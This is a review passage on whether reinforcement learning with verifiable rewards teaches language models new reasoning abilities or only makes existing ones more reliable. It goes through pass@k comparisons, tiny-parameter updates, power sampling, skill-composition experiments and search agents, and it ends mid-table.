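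Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, after reinforcement learning with GRPO that trained 13 parameters. Each parameter takes 16 bits, so the whole update occupies 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters gave 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning gave 95% and supervised fine-tuning gave 84%.

Morris and colleagues think that SFT does worse because it trains the model to reproduce every token of a solution, including incidental choices of wording, which uses up the limited capacity. The rewards in RL reflect only what separates right answers from wrong ones. This explanation is plausible, but the solutions used in SFT and RL also came from different sources, and Morris and colleagues note that SFT on the model's own answers might behave differently.

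#### The missing starting point

How much the 13 parameters added depends on the model's score before training, which the paper gives as 76% in its text and 88.2% in its table of results. The table takes its baselines from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where 88.2% is the score of the base model Qwen2.5-7B, not of the Instruct version. The 76% is harder to trace, but the same table lists 76.0% as the baseline of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which may be a coincidence or a mix-up.

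Other tests of the untrained Instruct model don't settle the matter. DeepBenchmark's *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct*, a third-party listing, gives a score of 91.6% on GSM8K. *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, a results page in the documentation for vLLM, a program for running models, gives 72.9% with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Untrained GSM8K score (%) | Where it comes from | Apparent gain at 91% (points) |
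|---|---|---|
| 72.9 | vLLM, Instruct model | 18.1 |
| 76 | Morris and colleagues, text | 15 |
| 88.2 | Zeng and colleagues, base model | 2.8 |
| 91.6 | DeepBenchmark, Instruct model | −0.6 |

A fair comparison would test both versions of the model in the same way. Morris and colleagues use the 76% in the text for their own comparison, and it is close to vLLM's result. But if another test procedure gives the untrained model 91.6%, most or all of the 15-point gain may come from correcting a habit that lowers the score in one set-up but not in another. The headline result would then be weak evidence of hidden mathematical ability.

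The paper's results for the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B are easier to interpret because the borrowed baseline matches the model named in the table. Training 392 parameters raised its average over six mathematics tests from 37.2% to 52.8%, compared with 59.5% when Zeng and colleagues trained all 7.6 billion. The small update produced 70% of the gain from full training. With 196 parameters, the average was only 43.7% and the MATH500 score was slightly below its starting point, so this model needed more than a few dozen parameters.

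In the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct runs, increasing the number of trained parameters from 13 to 100,352 raised the average score on the six tests only from 50.1% to 54.6%. Storage capacity evidently did not limit this model's performance, regardless of its score before training.

As in the one-problem experiments, the method worked less well on Llama than on Qwen. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen models generally need about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, some of these updates may help the model recall familiar material. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of full fine-tuning's results.

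### From a small update to prior ability

An update of 208 bits can't contain school arithmetic. It is the size of 26 characters of plain text, which is too short for one worked solution. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimated in *Physics of Language Models* that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 13 parameters would hold 26 bits. The ability to read a word problem, choose an operation and carry it out must therefore have come almost entirely from the parameters that training didn't change. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest, without testing it, that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for instance towards longer answers.

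Even if training adds very little information, it doesn't follow that the untrained model could already do the task. A short computer command can start a long installed program, but it can also connect several installed programs to do something that none of them does alone. Likewise, a small update might make a model apply one skill to the result of another when it had never combined them before. By Li and Liu's definition, this would count as teaching if the untrained model could not have produced the combination within a realistic number of attempts. Counting bits can't tell us whether it could, because selecting an existing procedure and connecting existing skills may both take very little information.

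A small update may also be hard to find. Thirteen sixteen-bit numbers have 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, and the GSM8K training run used about 90,000 graded attempts (7,500 problems, four answers to each, three passes) to find a good one. The size of the finished update is therefore a poor guide to how much work the search took. Once someone has found it, though, they can share its 26 bytes in a text message, and anyone with the same model can apply it with almost no effort.

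A few bits can also bring in knowledge from outside the model. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its answers by asking a more capable model yes/no questions. With at most ten replies per problem, it closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Ten replies carry at most 10 bits, but that is enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities, and the stronger model's knowledge determines which one. A few bits per problem may therefore include help that the small model couldn't have given itself. The TinyLoRA result still stands, because TinyLoRA uses the same 13 numbers for all of GSM8K, whereas the small model received new bits for every problem.

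The number of parameters that training needs depends on the task as well as on the model's prior ability. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) trained small image classifiers by adjusting a limited set of parameters, which random maps spread across the whole network. Sorting images into the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset required more of these parameters than sorting them into the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, although the two networks were almost the same size. There is therefore no fixed number of parameters below which training must be elicitation. The multiplication experiment avoids this problem by comparing training on the same task before and after the model has learned a relevant skill.

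For a pretrained model, a more direct test is to sample the version from before reinforcement learning many times on the problems the model seems to have learned to solve. If the training only made an existing ability more reliable, the earlier version should already solve those problems occasionally.

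## Whether the base model could already solve the problems, given many attempts

Comparing a model's pass@k before and after training is one way to test whether training taught it to solve new problems. If the base model, sampled often enough, solves every problem that the trained model solves, training has only raised the odds of success on each attempt. Du and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they resampled the 29 school problems.

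### Estimating pass@k

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts and a 92% chance in 256. If its success rate is 0.01% per attempt, the chance in 256 attempts is only 2.5%.

In practice nobody knows p. Testers sample n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

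pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. Averaging over all the problems gives the score for the test. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, whereas putting c/n in place of p in the first formula gives results that are too low on average. With one correct answer in 256, for instance, the estimator gives a pass@64 of exactly 25%, because the correct answer falls into a quarter of all possible choices. The simpler calculation gives 22%.

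When k equals n, the total number of attempts sampled per problem, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds and as failed otherwise. A pass@k curve is therefore noisiest at its right-hand end.

### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues made this test central to the debate about reinforcement learning. They mainly used models from Zeng and colleagues, who had trained Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters using GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Each base model and its trained version received the same prompt, without worked examples. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva Math, and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

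The trained models led at k = 1, but their curves rose more slowly, and the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, the 32B base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models with stronger AIME results, started almost 30 points ahead of their base models and still fell behind as k increased. The pattern was the same on programming problems and on mathematics problems with pictures.

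Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from the competition collection Omni-MATH, and followed both measures as training went on:

| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 (%) | MATH500, pass@1 (%) | MATH500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
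| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The MATH500 columns are relevant to one-example training, which raised a smaller Qwen model's score on this test from 36.0% to 73.6%. The base model in the table scores 34.5% in one attempt but solves 96.2% of the problems within 256, so very little of a 40-point rise could come from problems it never solved. Most could come from solving the others more reliably. The table also shows that the loss at large k grows gradually. After 150 steps the trained model was still slightly ahead on MATH500, and three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test.

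A trained model with a lower average could still solve some problems that the base model can't, so Yue and colleagues compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those. The starting model may have been unable to solve the other one, or it may have missed it by chance.

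The test can detect an ability that training has added. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by imitating solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested.

#### Later measurements

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues measured a newer pair of models on a larger set of AIME problems, 120 instead of 30. They drew 512 answers to each problem from each model:

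| Attempts (k) | Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 |

The trained model's lead over the base model stays at eight or nine points up to 64 attempts and disappears at 256. For the 8B version, the base model ends 1.5 points ahead.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, reports a similar result for Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma concluded that a longer run would not be worth the money and cancelled it. But the test had only 30 problems, so pass@64 fell by just one problem, from 20 solved to 19. Training also lowered the model's AIME score from 45.8% to 22.2% when it reasoned at length before answering, which suggests that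 this run did some broader damage.

It is unclear how many of the published crossings are real. Estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) developed a test for the whole curve and applied it to nine public models under typical limits on answer length. Only one crossing passed, narrowly, and it failed once Yang corrected for the number of comparisons. The nine included the four models from Zeng and colleagues that Yue and colleagues had relied on. All four curves visibly crossed, but the losses were too small to distinguish from noise. These results are weak evidence against a crossing, because the test often lacked the power to detect one. Yang estimates that even with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, the test would detect a loss as small as that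 of one of the nine models only about a fifth of the time.

The limit on answer length also affects the comparison. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one base model's answers but only 12.2% of its trained version's, and an answer without a conclusion counts as wrong. On the same 1,000 problems, the two models' curves did not cross at this limit. They crossed at 16,000 tokens and at 32,000, but only the crossing at 32,000 had statistical support. Yang then tested four trained models at the longest limit on 1,060 competition problems that they were unlikely to have trained on. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model by about two points at k = 128. Two with 7 billion showed no reliable loss, but their leads of 5.3 and 3.7 points at k = 1 shrank to roughly one point and zero at k = 128.

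The longest comparison used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the main model in the one-example experiments. Yang trained it with GRPO in four ways and tested it on 3,000 new problems. All four versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a version trained with SFT stayed ahead throughout. Trained models therefore don't always fall behind the base model, and many published examples of this are unreliable, but in most of these measurements their lead shrinks as the number of attempts grows.

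### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely answers more likely, sampling differently from the base model should have a similar effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

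Low-temperature sampling also favours likely text, but one token at a time. For example, if opening A leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and opening B leads to two answers with 30% each, then B is the more likely opening at 60%, and low-temperature sampling might pick it 84% of the time. Power sampling favours whole answers that are likely, so at the same strength it would pick A 61% of the time. It therefore tends to avoid openings that are likely overall but lead only to less likely answers.

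Computing these probabilities exactly would require a list of every possible answer. Karan and Du's program instead writes a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely the base model finds each one. It repeats this many times as the answer grows. The procedure uses no correct answers and changes no parameters, but it generates almost nine times as many tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with HumanEval as a programming test and GPQA as a test of advanced science questions:

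| Method | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO on MATH problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling produces 87% of the gain from GRPO on MATH500, and low temperature alone produces 67%. Making sampling less random thus achieves much of the apparent benefit of training. Power sampling beats GRPO on the coding benchmark HumanEval, but the GRPO model was trained only on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math also shows its clearest signs of contamination on MATH500, and a method that favours high-probability text would favour memorised solutions. Gains on GPQA and with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini make it unlikely that memorisation explains everything.

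Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered much less of the gain from reinforcement learning, between 18% and 27% on MATH500 for three base models. On AIME it brought no consistent improvement, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Part of the disagreement arises because Zhang and colleagues measured gains from a base model that already ran at a reduced temperature. Karan and Du's figure drops from 87% to 61% when measured from a low-temperature baseline. Differences in the models and the harder problems may explain the rest. The evidence that sampling can replace training on competition mathematics is therefore weak.

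*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster form of power sampling that concentrates the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain. The method reached 75.8% on MATH500 with the same Qwen model and, across the paper's tests, ran up to 12.6 times faster than standard power sampling.

### Lucky guesses

A model can find more correct answers by guessing when k is large. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. A base model that catches up at k = 1,024 might do so by luck.

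To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind those to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base and trained models each solved 25 such problems. The base model reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any working. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. Their programming results support the same conclusion, and guessing is an unlikely explanation for them because a program has to pass a whole set of test cases.

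In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning on a much larger scale and reached a different conclusion. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, using an 8B language model as the judge. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up. Under the stricter count, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its lead was much less clear on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and it had no lead on Minerva Math.

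The judge is the weak point, because accepting flawed solutions would overstate the base model's ability and rejecting correct but untidy ones would understate it. Wen and colleagues had it mark each solution several times and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Yue and colleagues' manual checks are individually more trustworthy, but they cover only a handful of problems and a smaller model. Guessing probably explains part of the base models' success on AIME after many attempts, but it is a poor explanation for their success on the programming tests.

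A model's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to its ability. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them, the model's answers came to depend less on the reasoning it wrote, and on 17, another model became less able to work out the answer from that reasoning. A model that is right nine times in ten is not guessing, even if its written working is poor, so success rates can reveal ability that reading the solutions would miss.

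### An unlimited number of attempts

The claim that the base model "could already" solve a problem means nothing without a stated number of attempts, which is why Li and Liu tie accessible support to a budget of attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given enough attempts.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) run into this difficulty in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* Their formal definition of capability expansion requires a problem that the base model cannot solve in any number of attempts. Almost no training would meet that definition if it were read strictly, so in practice their experiments require the base model to fail all of 64 attempts.

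Testing with a limited number of attempts can also miss an ability the base model already has. If the model fails a problem 256 times out of 256, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). If training raised the success rate from 0.5% to 50%, a tester with 256 attempts might well record a new ability. Yue and colleagues defend their limits of 128 and 1,024 attempts as practical, and the limits are reasonable for that purpose. Their results support the claim that the base model solves these problems within about a thousand attempts.

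*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes measuring the share of problems a model solves in at least a given percentage of attempts, such as 1%, 10% or 50%. This distinguishes a model that solves half the problems every time from one that solves all of them half the time, although both have a pass@1 of 50%.

### Fewer different answers

Some researchers conclude from the crossing that reinforcement learning shrinks what a model can do, but a loss of variety in the trained model's answers could also explain it. In 16 answers to the same AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 15.6 different openings from the base model and 3.2 from the trained one. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. A model that repeats itself gains less from each extra attempt, so its pass@k can fall behind the base model's even if it can still solve every problem it could before.

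Raising the temperature restores some of the variety. When Yue and colleagues raised it until the trained model's output was as unpredictable as the base model's, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. The experiment in which the trained model chose about 4% of the tokens and the base model wrote the rest was more successful. This combination almost matched the trained model at k = 1 and solved 67.5% of the AIME problems at k = 256, against 61.4% for the trained model alone. The useful choices from training were therefore compatible with a wider range of answers. But the combination runs both models at every step, so it doesn't show that the trained model still has everything the base model had.

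On a few problems, reinforcement learning costs a model correct solutions as well as variety. Yang found two AIME problems that a base model had solved equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Problems lost in this way were about 2% to 3% of those the base models could solve, and they accounted for the trained models' whole deficit at large k. The trained models nearly always gave complete, boxed answers to these problems, but settled on the same wrong result. Even when given up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct working, a trained model solved fewer than half of them. A fall in pass@k can thus combine harmless repetition with a few real losses, and the average doesn't separate the two. Anyone who still has the base model can use it to solve the lost problems.

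### From one success in 250 to a reliable success

For someone who wants to use a model, how often it succeeds may matter more than whether training taught it anything. A model that solves a problem once in 250 attempts needs about 750 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The user must then find the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones, which is easy for a program that comes with tests but may be impossible for advice the user cannot check. Training that makes the model succeed nine times in ten removes both obstacles, even if the base model could already produce every correct solution.

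Training does not always make a model reliable at problems the base model solves only occasionally, so a high pass@k does not predict what training will achieve. On the Omni-MATH test, Yue and colleagues' base model solved 69.1% of the problems within 256 attempts, but after 450 steps of training it solved only 28.3% in a single attempt. They found gaps of more than 40 points with all six algorithms they tested.

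The difference between rare and reliable success grows with the number of steps in a task. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step task right once in 250 attempts. It would complete the whole sequence about once in 10²⁴ tries, too rarely for any practical budget. If a user can check each step before going on, about 2,500 attempts at individual steps would be enough. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the task 60% of the time with no checking. Before training, then, the model could practically complete the task only if someone could check the steps. This may partly explain why Zhai and colleagues found that a trained search agent's advantage over its base model grew with the number of attempts, on questions where one search depends on the result of another.

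## When reinforcement learning adds an ability the base model lacks

A model may be able to do every step of a task but almost never finish it. If RLVR makes it finish reliably, the training has arguably added an ability, even though the model could already do each step. Much of the evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities comes from tasks of this kind. The clearest experiments use artificial tasks, where researchers control what the model knows before training.

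### Combining skills the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, defined a skill as the ability to work out what a particular function does to a string of characters. They made sure a language model had learned individual functions such as f and g, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to compute combinations it had never seen, including chains longer than any in its training. The ability also carried over to a different task, where the model knew the individual skills but had not practised combining them. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results. Since the tasks were synthetic, the results are unlikely to come from memorised test problems.

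Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled the pretraining in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a model on chains of simple symbol rewrites and then rewarded only correct final answers. They know everything the model saw in pretraining and can check each rewrite it makes, which is impossible with a model such as Qwen.

Other experiments found more limited gains. In *Select and Improve* (2026), each problem is a chain of calculations, each using the previous result. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped substantially if earlier SFT had included some two-part chains, but brought no improvement otherwise, even though the model had the individual skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately and often scored above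 69% on each, but their gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both.

Differences in the training may explain much of the disagreement. *OMEGA*'s training excluded problems that required both skills, so its models were never rewarded for combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. *Select and Improve* rewarded combinations, but only those of three or more parts. A model that never gets one of these right receives no reward, but one that has seen two-part combinations may occasionally succeed.

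The approach also helps with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a four-billion-parameter model had an average success rate of 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on the separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the rates were 78.4% and 58.5%. A model that succeeds 40% of the time can already combine problems, so the result shows that practice makes combination more reliable, which is a weaker finding than Yuan and colleagues'.

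A model can also learn some combinations better than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models handled more numbers than they had trained on and tree shapes they had not seen. The models mastered balanced solutions such as (a + b) × (c + d) first, and remained weak on those that nest to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

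### Agents that search for information

Search agents are a more practical example of combining steps. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first identify the director. An agent limited to one search per attempt cannot look up both facts, however many attempts it gets. Zhai and colleagues therefore measured pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction (in this case, searches). With T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k.

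Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps on 200 questions. Half of the questions required two searches that the agent could plan from the question alone. In the other half, the second search depended on the result of the first. The table shows how many of 100 new problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search. The models could not search on the mathematics problems, which served as a control.

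| Task | Before training | After SFT | After GRPO | Gained with GRPO | Lost with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what the agent can do specifically on tasks with dependent searches. But there was the same small net gain of four problems on each kind of search. If training had no effect and each changed problem were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time.

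The comparison with SFT is better evidence that dependent searches are different. GRPO solved nine of these questions that SFT did not, and SFT solved one that GRPO did not, a split that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. But much of that difference arises because SFT made the agent worse. On dependent searches, the trained agent was slightly behind the untrained one at a single attempt, with 33.5% against 36.3%, and moved ahead at around four attempts. In the mathematics studies, by contrast, the trained model usually started ahead and lost its lead as attempts increased.

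The agent did not learn to search for longer, since neither version improved much beyond two rounds. The untrained model also assigned higher probability to the trained agent's search queries than to its reasoning about the results. Zhai and colleagues infer that training shifted probability towards strategies the model already had, especially in how it used search results. This explanation makes the gain look more like elicitation than the "capability expansion" they claim.

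*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) reports much larger improvements with a stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air. In one of its tests, TREC-Biogen, the model writes reports that combine findings from a collection of about 27 million biomedical documents, and each report is scored by how many of the required facts it contains. For training, the model explored the collection and wrote its own practice questions, then attempted each one eight times. The researchers discarded questions that the model passed every time or failed every time. After three rounds of training, each building on the last, the score had risen from 66.0 to 85.0.

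The best of two reports from the trained model scored higher on average than the best of sixteen from the untrained one. Databricks concludes that the trained model solves in two attempts what the untrained model cannot solve in sixteen. But reports can earn partial credit, so the trained model could also get this result by writing slightly more complete reports on every question. Sixteen attempts is also a small number, since some base models needed hundreds to match their trained versions in mathematics.

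A second test, BrowseComp-Plus, has right-or-wrong answers. The untrained model failed some practice questions in all sixteen attempts, and 37.2% of these became at least partly solvable after a round of training that excluded them. Retesting the untrained model would also have produced some successes, because a model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing it sixteen times in a row.

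Databricks' experiments with the agent's summaries show more directly what training changed. Long searches produce more text than the model can handle at once, so the agent has to summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The untrained agent scored 44% on BrowseComp-Plus. The score rose to 54% when the trained model wrote only the summaries, 46% when it did only the searching, and 57% when it did both. Most of the improvement therefore came from better summaries. The untrained model could already write summaries, so training improved an existing skill that the long task depended on.

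Part of the gain may also have a simpler cause, which is that the agent learned to stop searching and answer. The untrained agent often reached the 200-step limit without settling on an answer. In the version trained on both tests, the median search on practice questions fell from 50 steps to 20 after one round. Learning to stop resembles the format effects in one-example training, although an agent that finishes its work is also more useful.

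### A little help from a teacher

Ordinary RLVR learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to create a training signal by giving the model a few worked solutions. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. Sample up to 256 answers to each problem and record how many attempts the model needs for its first success.
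2. Choose ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it does not solve within 256, and fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to these twenty.
3. Apply GRPO to a wider set of problems, chosen so that the model succeeds on enough of them to receive rewards.

After three rounds, they compared the result with ordinary RLVR. The table gives pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500:

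| Starting model | Before (%) | Ordinary RLVR (%) | With teacher and curriculum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

The average gain was 9.8 points, compared with a loss of 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. Across the five models, 226 of 538 previously unsolved cases became solvable. However, 350 cases were unsolved afterward, which implies that about 38 previously solvable cases became unsolved. These counts are approximate, since the paper lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but its percentages imply about 53.

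Twenty solutions per round are too few to cover the problems that became solvable, so the models must have generalised from them. But it is unclear what they learned, because some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 and 12.2% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, whereas the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, tested by Zhang and colleagues, solved 61.6% of a larger set of AIME problems in the same number of attempts. Something in the test, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have lowered the scores. If so, the teacher's tidy solutions could have helped by showing the models how to finish their answers. The main comparison does not include a model given only the teacher's solutions, which would help to separate their effect from that of reinforcement learning.

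### Starting early and training for longer

The mathematics studies that found little new ability mostly began with fully pretrained models. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. After only four billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@8 and pass@32 also rose. By ten billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning on pass@1, even though it showed the model no written solutions.

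The order of training mattered. When reinforcement learning followed SFT on the same questions, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen the solutions during SFT, so reinforcement learning could only refine them. They conclude that the narrowing seen in other studies comes from earlier SFT. Earlier SFT cannot fully explain the narrowing, because Yue and colleagues' base models had received none and their trained versions still fell behind them.

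A rise in pass@32 is also weak evidence of new ability. A model that already solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has a pass@32 of 15%, and training that raises its success rate to 5% raises pass@32 to 81%. Some runs on the earliest copies failed to improve, and the published gains leave those runs out, so the 18% shows what a successful run can achieve rather than a typical result.

Bansal and colleagues found that a copy with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. The starting score predicts the final score better than the gain, since a model that starts high can end high after improving little. For example, a model with four billion parameters started higher than the smaller model on the harder MATH problems but did not gain more. Adding ten billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining did increase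 its gain. The large amount of mathematics in the pretraining data may also explain why reinforcement learning worked so early in this study, while Mao and colleagues' OLMo-2 checkpoint gained almost nothing after 34 billion tokens.

*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere, argues that most reinforcement learning stops too soon and reports that prolonged training expands a model's reasoning boundaries. In a workshop version of the symbol-rewriting study, Abdulsalam (2026) describes the evidence as behaviour that the base model did not show even under extensive sampling. *The Invisible Leash: Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin* (2025), which shares four authors with *ProRL*, is more cautious. Bansal and colleagues cite it among those arguing that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing abilities. The objection to Yue and colleagues' test applies here too, because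 no finite number of failures proves that the base model could never succeed.

### Differences from training on one problem

One-example training changes several conditions at once compared with these experiments:

| Training | Practice problems | Length | Interaction | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-example training | One | Up to 2,000 steps | None | One recorded answer |
| Zhai and colleagues | 200 questions | 1,000 steps | Up to five rounds of search | Correct answers |
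| *KARL*, biomedical reports | Questions the model wrote | Three rounds | Repeated searches | A document collection |
| Cai and colleagues | Part of a set of about 17,000 | Three rounds | None | Twenty teacher solutions per round |
| Bansal and colleagues | Many school-level problems | Until progress stopped | None | Correct answers |

Training length alone does not show whether reinforcement learning elicited an ability or taught it. The longest one-example runs took twice as many steps as the search agent's training. However, a varied set of problems can keep giving the model ones it has only just become able to solve, whereas a single problem soon stops presenting new difficulties. *KARL* used this by having each improved model write the next round's questions.

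Interaction brings in facts that are not in the model's parameters, but the untrained agents had the same search tools, so training could only improve how they used them. Only Cai and colleagues supplied complete solutions that the model had not written, so their study gave the model the most obvious route to new knowledge. None of these experiments varies one condition while holding the others fixed, so they do not show which condition matters most.

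### Two attempts to draw the line

Li and Liu base their distinction between elicitation and creation on an analogy with free energy, a quantity in physics that balances a system's energy against its disorder. In the analogy, highly rewarded answers have low energy, and the KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The best trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/β) and then normalizes, where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a wrong answer is initially 1,000 times as likely as the correct one, and the correct answer earns a reward of 1 while the wrong one earns 0. The correct answer becomes more likely than the wrong one once β falls below about 0.145. A small change in β can therefore make the score jump without the model gaining any new ability.

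Li and Liu divide possible gains into four regimes:

| Regime | Before training | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model often produces the behaviour | Examples or rewards make it more consistent |
| Tail reweighting | It succeeds rarely, but within a large number of attempts | Rewards pick out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | It loses its way at unlikely intermediate steps | Search, tools or rewards for partial progress keep it going |
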